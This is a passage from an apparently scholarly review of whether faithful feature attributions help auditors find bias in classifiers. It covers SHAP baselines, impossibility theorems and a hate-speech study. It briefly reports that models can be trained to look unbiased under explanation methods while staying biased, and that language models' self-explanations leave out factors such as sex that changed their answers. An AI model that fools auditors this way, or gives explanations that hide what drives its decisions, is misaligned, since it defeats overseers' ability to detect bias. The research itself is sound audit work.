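Sufficiency is the easiest to refute. Suppose the auditor asks for an explanation of the toxicity classifier and receives a complete printout of its weights. Colin and colleagues use this case to show that an explanation can be entirely faithful and still too complex for anyone to understand. The printout leaves out nothing about the model's dependence on "Muslim", but the auditor can't find it there, so the assumption that she can read the dependence off the explanation fails. She could load the weights into a computer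 and run the swap test, but then she would be testing the model instead of reading an explanation of it.

Attributions can be too long to read, even though they are far simpler than a printout. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. They therefore limit the number of words in a LIME explanation, which makes it easier to read but may leave out a word that matters. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs a short list, though one looking only for "Muslim" could search a long one.

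Even a short explanation can mislead while meeting an accepted definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss classifiers with two parts, a selector that highlights some words and a predictor that receives only those words. Researchers count the highlight as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector could determine the class itself and encode it in the position of the highlight, for instance by choosing words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another. Readers would then learn nothing from the highlighted words about how the model reached its prediction.

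To check whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess such classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On news articles with four possible topics, it guessed right 35% to 42% of the time for three systems, against 25% by chance. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions. The words that indicate the topic may simply appear in different places in different kinds of article. A stricter definition of faithfulness could rule out such highlights, but it would not help with the printout.

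Whether faithfulness is necessary depends on how much of the explanation has to be right. The individual unfairness measure of Wang and colleagues, for example, reports only how the score changes when someone swaps the group word. It compares the original score with the average score over the other groups. If the toy comment scores 0.81 with "Muslim", 0.22 with "Christian" and 0.60 with "Jewish", the measure is 0.81 − 0.41 = 0.40. It detects this kind of bias perfectly because the bias is defined as the difference it reports.

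The tool explains the comment as a whole very poorly, though, because it gives no score for "family", "cooking" or any other word, even if one of them matters more than "Muslim". If an evaluator filled in the missing scores with zeros, most faithfulness metrics would penalise the tool for every important word it skipped. The 0.40 might also do badly on these metrics, since removing a word is a different test from swapping it. So an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the whole input to be useful for finding one bias.

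Faithfulness is still necessary in a narrower sense. The attribution score for the group word has to depend on how the model uses that word, or an auditor can't use the score to tell the comments where the word mattered from the ones where it didn't. Wang and colleagues note that people can train a model to look unbiased under some explanation methods while it still makes biased predictions. The auditor may then be worse off with an explanation than without one, because it gives her a reason to stop looking for bias.

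Only the predictive claim matters for choosing a method, and neither thought experiment settles it. Faithfulness could predict usefulness fairly well among real attribution methods even though a printout is useless and a swap tool is useful. It is reasonable to expect this because an attribution method computes every word's score by the same procedure, so a method that is accurate about most words should usually be accurate about "Muslim" too.

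The trouble is that a metric judges the whole list of scores, while the auditor needs one entry. Suppose a ten-word comment contains two insults and an identity word, and two methods explain it as follows:

| Word | Effect of removing it | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First insult | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second insult | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Identity word | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0 | 0 |

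Measuring infidelity by removing one word at a time gives 0.1²/10 = 0.001 for Method A and 0.2²/10 = 0.004 for Method B. Method A scores four times better, but it misses the identity word completely. Method B is exactly right about the identity word but scores worse because it underrates an insult. The fourth premise is therefore too weak to support the conclusion. Even if a metric correctly ranks methods by accuracy over all features, their ranking on the one feature the auditor cares about can be different.

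The correlation between faithfulness and usefulness also depends on which methods one compares. Suppose three of eight methods produce little better than noise. Those three will score badly on faithfulness and find no bias, which could be enough to produce a strong correlation across all eight. But an auditor would already have dropped them and would be choosing among the other five, where the correlation may be much weaker or absent. So faithfulness could be necessary, in the narrow sense, and still be a poor guide to the best method.

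### Explanations that help predict the model

The best recent support for the argument comes from two studies that judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model will do. Researchers can measure this kind of usefulness without agreeing on which words should matter.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, try to rebuild a model's outputs from its explanations. For SHAP and LIME, they average the attributions from many inputs into a curve for each feature, showing the typical attribution at each value of that feature. They then predict the model's output on a new input by reading a value off each curve and adding these values to a constant. They fit nothing else, so fitting can't compensate for a poor explanation. They also test partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects, which produce such curves directly.

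Their score is R², which is 1 if the rebuilt predictor reproduces the model exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the model's average output. Across 13 real tabular datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP scored 0.80, accumulated local effects 0.71, partial dependence 0.70 and LIME 0.54. LIME scored low partly because its attributions were too small. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to fit, its score rose to 0.76. The score also depends on what an explanation contains, since SHAP's fell to −0.42 when they shuffled the values along each curve.

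Selbæk and Hammer then compared their score with established metrics, including faithfulness correlation, one of the removal-based metrics. The rank correlation between the two was 0.628 when all datasets, models and methods were pooled. An auditor, however, has to choose a method for one particular model. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked the four methods separately for each model and dataset split, the correlation averaged 0.452. Two rankings of four methods have a rank correlation of 0.4 if the best method in one comes third in the other and the remaining three stay in the same order. For infidelity, another established metric, the correlation was 0.120 when pooled and 0.433 when the methods were ranked separately.

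They also deliberately damaged explanations, by adding noise or shuffling the curves, and tested which metrics scored the damaged versions as worse. Faithfulness correlation ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one 98% of the time on average. Infidelity did well with heavy noise but ranked the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. So at least one standard metric is very good at detecting damaged explanations, but this is much easier than ranking four working methods, where its agreement with the prediction score was only moderate.

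The correlation supports the argument less than it appears to. Selbæk and Hammer place their own score in the same family as the faithfulness metrics, so they found that two ways of measuring faithfulness partly agree. That mildly supports the premise about metrics, but no one in the study read the explanations or looked for a bias. Selbæk and Hammer also warn that a method could spread its information over forty features, score well and be useless to a practitioner.

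*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that explain their own answers. The results bear on whether an explanation that contains real information about a model is also useful. They don't show which attribution method to use, because these explanations are ordinary text rather than scores for each input feature.

The 18 models in the study answered yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a person described in census data earned more than $50,000, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted what each model would answer to a slightly different question, usually one with one or two details changed. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. Mayne and colleagues report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

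gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised prediction accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which closed about 35% of the 27.5-point gap to perfect accuracy. By this measure, every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. To check whether the explanations contained information specific to the model, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. Other models' explanations therefore provided most of the benefit, perhaps because the models decide in similar ways or because any sensible explanation makes the predictor more consistent.

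Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was an executive. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise identical. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both had changed, so one can't tell which altered the answer. Across the income questions, changing race did not make misleading explanations more common, but changing education level did.

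A cleaner example comes from a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to let a car hit a barrier and kill the four men inside rather than swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. Both explained that it was better not to swerve. When Mayne and colleagues swapped only the sexes, both models chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so chance may have played a part. But if the answers did depend on sex, an auditor could not have guessed it from the explanations. The gain from explanations was also lowest on these dilemmas, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, it was 9.4% for one model and 2.9% for another. The datasets differ in many ways, so their subject may not explain the low gains, but the results are discouraging for anyone who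 wants to find social bias.

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behavior, so, as with planted shortcuts, one number measures both faithfulness and usefulness. Usefulness for finding bias needs a separate measure, because a serious bias may affect few answers. Suppose a lender's model would change its decision for 2 of every 100 applicants if their race were different. A reader given an explanation that left out race but was otherwise correct could predict the model's decision after such a change 98% of the time without learning that race mattered.

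## The question an attribution answers and the question an auditor asks

A model's output can depend on a feature in more than one way. For example, a comment's toxicity score may fall when someone deletes the word "Muslim", or when someone replaces it with "Christian", and either can happen without the other. An attribution method's formula determines which kind of dependence it measures. People expect faithful attributions to expose bias because such attributions should give high scores to the features the output depends on, but a perfectly accurate attribution can still mislead an auditor who cares about a different kind of dependence.

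### Deleting a word and swapping it

Occlusion measures what happens when a word disappears, and so do comprehensiveness and the other removal-based metrics. An auditor who looks for individual unfairness wants to know whether the score would have been the same if the comment had mentioned a different group. Deletion and substitution can give opposite answers:

| Comment | Original score | Score after the swap | Score with the word masked | Occlusion | Change from the swap |
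|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About race | 0.8 ("black") | 0.8 ("white") | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| About religion | 0.8 ("Muslim") | 0.5 ("Christian") | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both occlusion scores are correct. In the comment about race, the classifier may have learned that comments mentioning any race tend to be toxic, so masking the word lowers the classifier's score even though it treats the two groups the same. An auditor who took the 0.3 as a sign of unequal treatment would raise a false alarm. In the comment about religion, masking "Muslim" leaves the classifier's score unchanged, and only replacing it with "Christian" lowers the score. An auditor who saw the zero would miss the unfair treatment.

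The classifier's behaviour on the first comment may still be a problem. If any mention of race raises the toxicity score, the classifier will wrongly flag people who are discussing discrimination. Occlusion can detect this problem but the swap test can't, so neither test is better in general.

A removal-based faithfulness metric makes the auditor's problem worse by penalizing the score she needs. Suppose a method gave her that score, 0.3 for "Muslim" in the second comment. Infidelity, measured by removing that word, would be a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 for that method and zero, the best possible value, for occlusion.

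Writing s for the classifier's score, the gap between occlusion and the swap is easy to find:

s("Muslim") − s(mask) = [s("Muslim") − s("Christian")] + [s("Christian") − s(mask)]

The left side is the occlusion score, and the first bracket is the effect of the swap. The second bracket is the error, which depends on how differently the classifier treats "Christian" and an empty slot. For the comment about religion, this error is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which cancels the effect of the swap.

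The error matters little if it is about the same for every comment and the auditor only wants to rank the comments. Suppose the swap lowers the scores of three comments by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the error is always 0.2. Occlusion then gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which puts the comments in the right order even though every number is wrong. So occlusion could still be good at flagging biased predictions. How good it is depends on how much the error varies between comments, which has to be measured on real classifiers. Wang and colleagues give the difference between masking and swapping as one reason why faithfulness did not track bias detection in their hate-speech experiments.

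The L2 norm of the gradient is arguably a little closer to the auditor's question, because it covers moves of the word's embedding in any direction, including toward "Christian". But it only describes tiny moves, and the embedding of "Christian" may be far away.

### One word among many

Wang and colleagues' other reason is that faithfulness metrics evaluate the scores of all the words, while the auditor uses only the score of the sensitive token, as the ten-word comment with two insults illustrated.

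A method can also order the words in each comment correctly and still mislead an auditor. Comprehensiveness depends only on that order, but an auditor looking for the most biased predictions compares the same word's attribution across comments. Suppose in one comment, masking an insult lowers the model's score by 0.6 and masking "Muslim" lowers it by 0.3. In a second comment, masking "Muslim" lowers the score by 0.05 and no other word matters. If the effects are additive, a method that rescales its attributions to sum to 1 gives "Muslim" 0.33 in the first comment and 1 in the second.

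This ranking is perfect within each comment, so no other method can score higher on comprehensiveness. But the auditor would read the second comment first, even though the word mattered six times as much in the first. Attention weights could in principle have this problem, because each token's attention weights over the text also sum to 1. Wang and colleagues tried normalising the attributions and found that the raw scores worked best.

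The test set can hide failures too. An evaluator usually averages a faithfulness metric over many texts. If only 5% of them name a social group, a method could be useless on every group word and still score almost as well. Testing only on texts that name a group helps, but the group word is still only one of perhaps twenty words in each text, and often not the most influential.

### What the baseline contributes

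The choice of baseline can also mislead an auditor. Besides masks and zeros, Sarpong and Commey list the average input, a random sample from the training data, and a blurred version of an image as baselines.

Consider a bank's model that adds up separate contributions to an applicant's risk score. Being recorded as a woman contributes 0.6 and being recorded as a man contributes 0.4, so swapping the gender always changes the score by 0.2. The auditor computes SHAP values with the bank's past applicants as the baseline. For a model like this, the attribution for gender is the applicant's own contribution minus the average contribution in the baseline:

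| Past applicants | Average contribution | Attribution for a woman | Attribution for a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% men | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 90% men | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

In the second row, gender looks almost irrelevant for men. If current applicants resemble past ones, nine out of ten explanations the auditor reads will show an attribution of −0.02 for gender, and she could easily conclude that the model ignores gender. The bias is the same in both rows, and only the make-up of the baseline has changed.

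She can recover the bias by subtracting a man's attribution from a woman's, which gives 0.2 in both rows. This works because gender contributes the same amount whatever the applicant's other features are. If gender mattered more for young applicants than for old ones, the difference would depend on which man and woman she compared.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this dependence on the baseline can make an attribution useless for answering some questions about a model. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have.

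Completeness is the property that Integrated Gradients has for a single baseline input, extended here to a baseline distribution:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here X is an input drawn at random from that distribution.

Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), feature j gets the same attribution as it would if the model were f_j alone.

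Both properties sound harmless, but for such a model they leave the method no freedom. The function f_j has only one feature, so completeness assigns the whole difference to that feature:

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]

This is the formula behind the bank example. It contains the function's value at the input and its average over the baseline, and it hardly depends on how the function behaves near the input.

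Auditors often want to know about that behaviour. To check for a spurious feature, they might ask whether the output changes when feature j varies within the small range from x_j − δ to x_j + δ. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model is constant in feature j over this range, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. A test takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

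Specificity is the probability that the test does not reject when the model is constant, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects when the model varies. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects at random with probability 0.3 has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Whatever probability they choose, specificity equals 1 − sensitivity.

The theorem says that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better than the coin:

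specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

It assumes that the model could be any piecewise linear function, a class that networks built from the common ReLU unit can represent.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but receive the same attribution. Suppose the bank's model also adds a contribution for age. An applicant is 40, and half of the baseline applicants are 25 and the other half 60. Here are four possible curves for the contribution of age:

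| Model | Age 25 | Age 36 | Age 40 | Age 44 | Age 60 | Attribution at age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flat near 40 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B, rising near 40 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C, falling near 40 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D, flat near 40 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Models A, B and C all give a risk score of 0.3 at age 40 and average 0.3 over the baseline, so age gets an attribution of zero in each. Yet near age 40, being a few years older doesn't change the score in A, raises it in B and lowers it in C. Model D is identical to A near age 40 but gets a different attribution because it gives 60-year-olds different scores. If the baseline included people close to 40, bending the curve there would shift the average, but changing the curve at other ages could shift it back.

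Suppose a test rejects the null hypothesis with probability r whenever the attribution is zero. It is right about A with probability 1 − r and right about B with probability r, and these probabilities add up to 1. With r = 0.9, the test would usually reject the null hypothesis, correctly for B but wrongly for A. The theorem defines specificity and sensitivity by the models on which the test does worst, so their sum can't be more than 1 either.

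The attribution can also have the wrong sign, even for a function without sharp bends, such as f(x) = x² − x. Let x be an applicant's income on a scale where 0 is average, and let f(x) be the contribution of income to the risk score. The baseline takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so x has a mean of 0 and x² has a mean of 0.6. For an applicant with x = 1:

φ = f(1) − E[f(X)] = 0 − (0.6 − 0) = −0.6

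The attribution correctly shows that this applicant's income gives her a lower risk score than the baseline average. That average is high only because the model gives people with low incomes a high score, f(−1) = 2. She would be wrong to conclude that earning slightly more would lower her score further, because the slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1.

The gradient gets this case right because it is the slope, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't complete. But the gradient describes the score only near the input. Extending the slope from x = 1 down to x = −1 predicts that the score will fall by 2, but it rises by 2.

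### What happened with trained networks

Credit models aren't built to fool attribution methods, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks. They repeatedly trained networks to high accuracy on real tabular and image data and computed attributions for various features. They then checked the attributions against whether the network's output was flat or varied as the feature changed near the input being explained.

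Bilodeau and colleagues plotted ROC curves alongside accuracy, because accuracy alone would not have shown whether the attributions helped. If 80% of features matter, always answering "it matters" is right 80% of the time. A test declares that a feature matters when its attribution passes some threshold, and the ROC curve plots the test's sensitivity against its false alarm rate as the threshold changes. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

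On some of the tabular datasets, methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the plain gradient, did better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing.

The tabular result is a problem for treating completeness as a test of faithfulness, because the methods that satisfy completeness were worse at detecting reliance on a feature. But faithfulness may still be relevant. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient has the lowest infidelity when the evaluator makes small changes to one feature at a time. An auditor who chose a method by that version of infidelity would have picked the gradient, which was also the more useful method on those datasets. So a faithfulness metric may predict usefulness reasonably well when it tests the same kind of change to the input that the auditor has in mind.

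The theorem can't fully explain the image results, because the gradient did badly there too. One possible reason is that each feature was a single pixel. An image classifier's output rarely depends much on one pixel, so the difference between a pixel that matters and one that doesn't may be too small to detect. Auditors usually look for larger objects, such as a hospital tag that covers hundreds of pixels, and a method could fail on single pixels but highlight the tag as a whole.

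### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about what users can infer from the attributions of methods that have two specific properties. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both, so Sarpong and Commey can't be right to describe the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. For every model that a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong, but the theorem doesn't establish how often the second kind occurs in practice. Attributions may well be less misleading for trained models than for B and C. Selbæk and Hammer's predictors, built from SHAP values alone, reproduced real tabular models fairly well, which would be surprising if the attributions were usually arbitrary.

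Those predictors used many explanations, whereas the theorem concerns a single one. In Model B, the attributions for applicants aged 36, 40 and 44 are −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so an auditor who computed all three would see that the risk rises with age. But each SHAP value requires many runs of the model, and she could have got the same answer by running it three times with different ages. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly once the question is clear.

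The theorem does not apply to simple models. If the model is linear, with f_j(x_j) = w·x_j, the attribution is w times the difference between the feature's value and its baseline average. Anyone who knows that difference can divide the attribution by it to recover w, unless the difference is zero.

The restriction to small changes matters more for text, because one word can't be changed slightly into another. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the swap test, which replaces "Muslim" with "Christian", but the same reasoning applies. If the baseline is a masked word and the model adds up a contribution from each word, a complete and linear attribution for "Muslim" is its contribution minus the mask's. This doesn't depend on the contribution of "Christian", so a fair classifier and an unfair one can give "Muslim" the same attribution. If the auditor used "Christian" as the baseline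 word, the attribution for this kind of model would equal the effect of the swap, which is what she wants to know.

### Changing the method or restricting the model

The theorem needs both properties, so one response is to give one up. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with simple functions, each nonzero in only one region of the input space, whose explanations are hard to dispute. It then adds up those explanations to explain the full model. *VARSHAP* (2025) argues, much as Bilodeau and colleagues do, that SHAP can misrepresent what happens around the input because it depends on the model's global behaviour. The paper proposes a local alternative based on variance.

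*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which attributes a language model's outputs to its internal components, has neither property. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing it computes, and their sum can't be tied to the model's output. It also isn't linear. If it ran on a single component, that component's score would stay at its starting value of zero, so linearity would force every score to be zero.

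Escaping the theorem is no evidence that a method works, however. A list of random numbers is neither complete nor linear.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, blame the complexity of the model instead. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the observed output on the given input. From these, they keep only the models that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if this second step makes the set less complex, as measured by its ability to fit random labels, a standard measure in learning theory.

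By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. If the function is a straight line with tiny, steep ripples, for example, the gradient at a point depends on the ripple there and doesn't indicate the direction of the line. SHAP also uses the model's behaviour away from the input, but it is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its behaviour at points that share at least one feature value with that input, and a deep enough tree can behave in any way at other points.

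Both methods become informative when the possible models are simple enough. The gradient requires a limit on how steep the function is and how fast its slope changes, while SHAP requires a limit on the depth of the tree. A developer can also make the gradient informative by guaranteeing that it changes only slowly around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, users can't deduce anything tangible from the usual explanations. They doubt that such explanations are suitable for audits or for the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

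They also give an example of a faithful but useless explanation, one that only repeats the model's output. This explanation depends on the model and the input and is not fabricated, but the user already knew the output.

Günther and colleagues' conclusion about audits seems too strong. Informativeness in their sense is about the model as a whole, and an auditor may need only one fact. For example, the explanation "the same applicant, recorded as a man, would have got the loan" is direct evidence of individual unfairness. Yet they prove that, for rich classes of models, an explanation that only names one input with a different outcome is uninformative, because it rules out so little about the model's behaviour elsewhere. They anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to explain one decision, and reply that every practical method also probes the model at other points, so one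 can't judge a method by looking at explanations in isolation. That is a good reason to consider the wider class of models when evaluating a method, but it doesn't make the applicant's case any less clear.

It is also hard to tell which real models are simple enough. Günther and colleagues point out that some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, and they don't yet have a way to measure how much information an explanation carries. Even small models can have misleading attributions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a two-feature regression model whose SHAP scores mislead about which feature matters. Its designers chose the model's values to produce this result, so, like the impossibility theorem, it shows that attributions can mislead but not how often they do.

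Another impossibility result concerns retraining. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, verified by the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If postcode and income carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on postcode and the next an equally good model that relies on income. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs. Averaging the attributions over many models makes them more stable, but the average no longer separates the correlated features. The instability matters to a developer who wants to know what a model will learn from her data. An auditor examining one deployed model can accept it, because she needs to know what that model does, and averaging over others could hide its reliance on postcode.

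*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on explanation methods until researchers have defined exactly what they measure. It accepts the usual criticisms of these methods mainly as guidance for research. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the theorem rules out using SHAP. But an auditor still has to know which inferences are unsafe, such as concluding from a near-zero attribution that the model ignores the feature.

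### Features that a model uses properly

Conversely, a high attribution doesn't always indicate a shortcut, even when it is entirely accurate about the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model make better use of another feature.

Suppose the brightness of a bone in an X-ray, x₁, is the sum of a sign of disease and the brightness added by the scanner. The brightness of an empty corner of the image, x₂, is the scanner's contribution alone. The model f = x₁ − x₂ cancels that contribution and recovers the sign of disease exactly. The corner is unrelated to the disease, but its gradient is −1, the same size as the bone's. SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients also give non-zero scores to variables like the corner.

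The model uses the empty corner to correct for the scanner's effect on the image, though an auditor who saw the corner light up would probably suspect a shortcut like the hospital tag. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats highlighting the corner as a fault in the attribution methods, but the methods describe the model correctly, since changing x₂ changes the output. A removal-based faithfulness metric would therefore give a method a higher score for doing so. To find out whether the corner is a shortcut, the auditor has to know how the scanner affects the image.

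## A direct test on hate-speech classifiers

To learn how often a faithful method misses bias in practice, researchers have to score the same methods on both faithfulness and bias detection. Wang and colleagues did this with 16 versions of common attribution methods, applied to models that detect hate speech.

The study uses comments from two public datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and covers three kinds of bias: race (black or white), gender (female or male) and religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). For each kind of bias, every comment mentions only one of the groups, so it is clear which words to swap. The study leaves out comments that use slurs for a group, because a slur is a reasonable basis for calling a comment toxic.

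They fine-tuned BERT and the closely related RoBERTa as toxicity classifiers. They also prompted three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to judge whether each comment was toxic. They excluded models that reason step by step before answering, because the attributions for those models pointed mostly to the model's own reasoning rather than to the comment. We therefore can't conclude much about such models from these results.

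Wang and colleagues got eight of the 16 versions from four methods: the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They pooled each method's coordinate scores once by the mean and once by the L2 norm. Two more versions are occlusion with and without the sign of its scores. Three use attention: the raw weights, and two ways of tracing them through the layers, called rollout and flow. The other three are KernelSHAP, DecompX and Progressive Inference. DecompX follows each word's contribution through all the components of a transformer, and they ran it only on BERT and RoBERTa. Progressive Inference uses the predictions that a language model would make partway through the text, and they ran it only on the language models. They therefore ran 15 versions on each model.

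### From a comment to a correlation

The detection score starts with what Wang and colleagues call sensitive token reliance. If aⱼ is the attribution of token j for the predicted class, the reliance score is:

reliance(x) = aⱼ*, where j* is the sensitive token with the largest |aⱼ|

With f(x) as the probability of the predicted class, the formula for individual unfairness is:

IU(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x with group g′) over the other groups g′ |

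Suppose a classifier labels the comment "My black neighbour says the black church on our street is closing" non-toxic with a probability of 0.70, and changing both sensitive tokens to "white" raises the probability to 0.90. The individual unfairness is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The classifier labels both versions non-toxic, but it is less confident about the original.

Now suppose the method is occlusion. Masking the first "black" raises the probability of "non-toxic" from 0.70 to 0.78, so that token's score is −0.08. Masking the second raises it from 0.70 to 0.82, for a score of −0.12. The reliance score is the one with the larger absolute value, −0.12.

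This comment belongs with the others that mention black people and that the classifier calls non-toxic. If there were only four of them, the scores might look like this:

| Comment | Reliance, signed | Reliance, unsigned | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour and church | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Second | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Fourth | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

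The Pearson correlation between signed reliance and unfairness is −0.46. Wang and colleagues take its absolute value, 0.46. They do the same for every combination of predicted class and group (four for race), and the average of these values is the fairness correlation.

Fairness correlations are averages of absolute values, so even a useless method scores above zero by chance. The race test in Civil Comments had 4,000 comments. If these were divided evenly among the four combinations, an attribution with no relation to unfairness would get a fairness correlation of about 0.025.

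### Which versions found the bias

Occlusion and the L2 versions of gradient, input times gradient and DeepLIFT generally detected bias best across the models, datasets and kinds of bias. Occlusion was strongest on BERT, and the L2 versions were strongest on Qwen3-4B. In most cases, the correlation for these methods was statistically significant in all combinations of class and group, or all but one.

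On Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues used the L2 norm of the gradient to flag the half of the 4,000 comments with the highest reliance scores for race. Average unfairness was 5.02 percentage points among the flagged comments and 0.09 among the rest, so the flagged half contained about 98% of all the unfairness. The fairness correlations still look low, at only 0.32 for this method on race, because they also depend on how well the scores predict the amount of unfairness in each comment.

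The model's confidence may explain some of this success. When a predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, it hardly changes with the group word, even if the model's raw scores depend on that word. The gradient on the word and the individual unfairness are then both close to zero. An auditor might therefore find many of the same comments by ranking them by the model's uncertainty. Comparing the methods with that ranking would show how much the attribution on the group word adds.

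### Faithfulness and detection side by side

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness for race bias in Civil Comments, on BERT and Qwen3-4B. They used comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over four cut-offs (5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens). They replaced removed tokens with a mask token for BERT and a padding token for Qwen3-4B. The table shows 11 of the 16 versions, with faithfulness in percentage points. Higher is better for comprehensiveness and the fairness correlation, and lower is better for sufficiency.

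| Method | BERT: compre-hensiveness | BERT: sufficiency | BERT: fairness correlation | Qwen3-4B: compre-hensiveness | Qwen3-4B: sufficiency | Qwen3-4B: fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 | – | – | – |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 20.05 | 13.73 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, unsigned | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 22.48 | 20.36 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean | 10.68 | −0.36 | 0.45 | 14.21 | 16.12 | 0.04 |
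| Integrated Gradients, L2 | 4.81 | 3.02 | 0.57 | 12.33 | 16.86 | 0.25 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 7.44 | 1.70 | 0.30 | 9.99 | 18.82 | 0.17 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 4.89 | 2.95 | 0.49 | 12.35 | 16.27 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.77 | 6.16 | 0.06 | 11.41 | 17.50 | 0.06 |
| Gradient, L2 | 4.82 | 2.99 | 0.50 | 12.30 | 16.09 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.99 | 2.30 | 0.21 | 11.49 | 17.86 | 0.02 |
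| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 17.20 | 0.14 |

On BERT, DecompX is the most faithful method by both metrics, but its fairness correlation is only 0.40. Attention detects bias as well as signed occlusion does, although occlusion's comprehensiveness is about three times as high. On Qwen3-4B, the mean version of Integrated Gradients has higher comprehensiveness than the L2 norm of the gradient, but it is nearly useless for finding bias.

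The faithfulness scores are comparable only within one model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model. Its example uses two linear models with four inputs each. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When every input is 1, perfectly correct attributions get a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on one input. So occlusion's higher score on Qwen3-4B (20.05) than on BERT (13.16) doesn't mean that it explains Qwen3-4B better. The limits also differ between inputs, so comments for which the model's output can fall further have more influence on the average. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for its model and input.

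Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear link between faithfulness and bias detection, and they advise against choosing a method for fairness work by its faithfulness alone. The rank correlations (Spearman's) below are this reference's own calculations from their scores for all 15 versions per model. They compare the methods' order on faithfulness with their order on bias detection. A positive value means that more faithful methods tended to detect bias better.

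| Model | Comprehensiveness and fairness correlation | Sufficiency (reversed) and fairness correlation |
|---|---|---|
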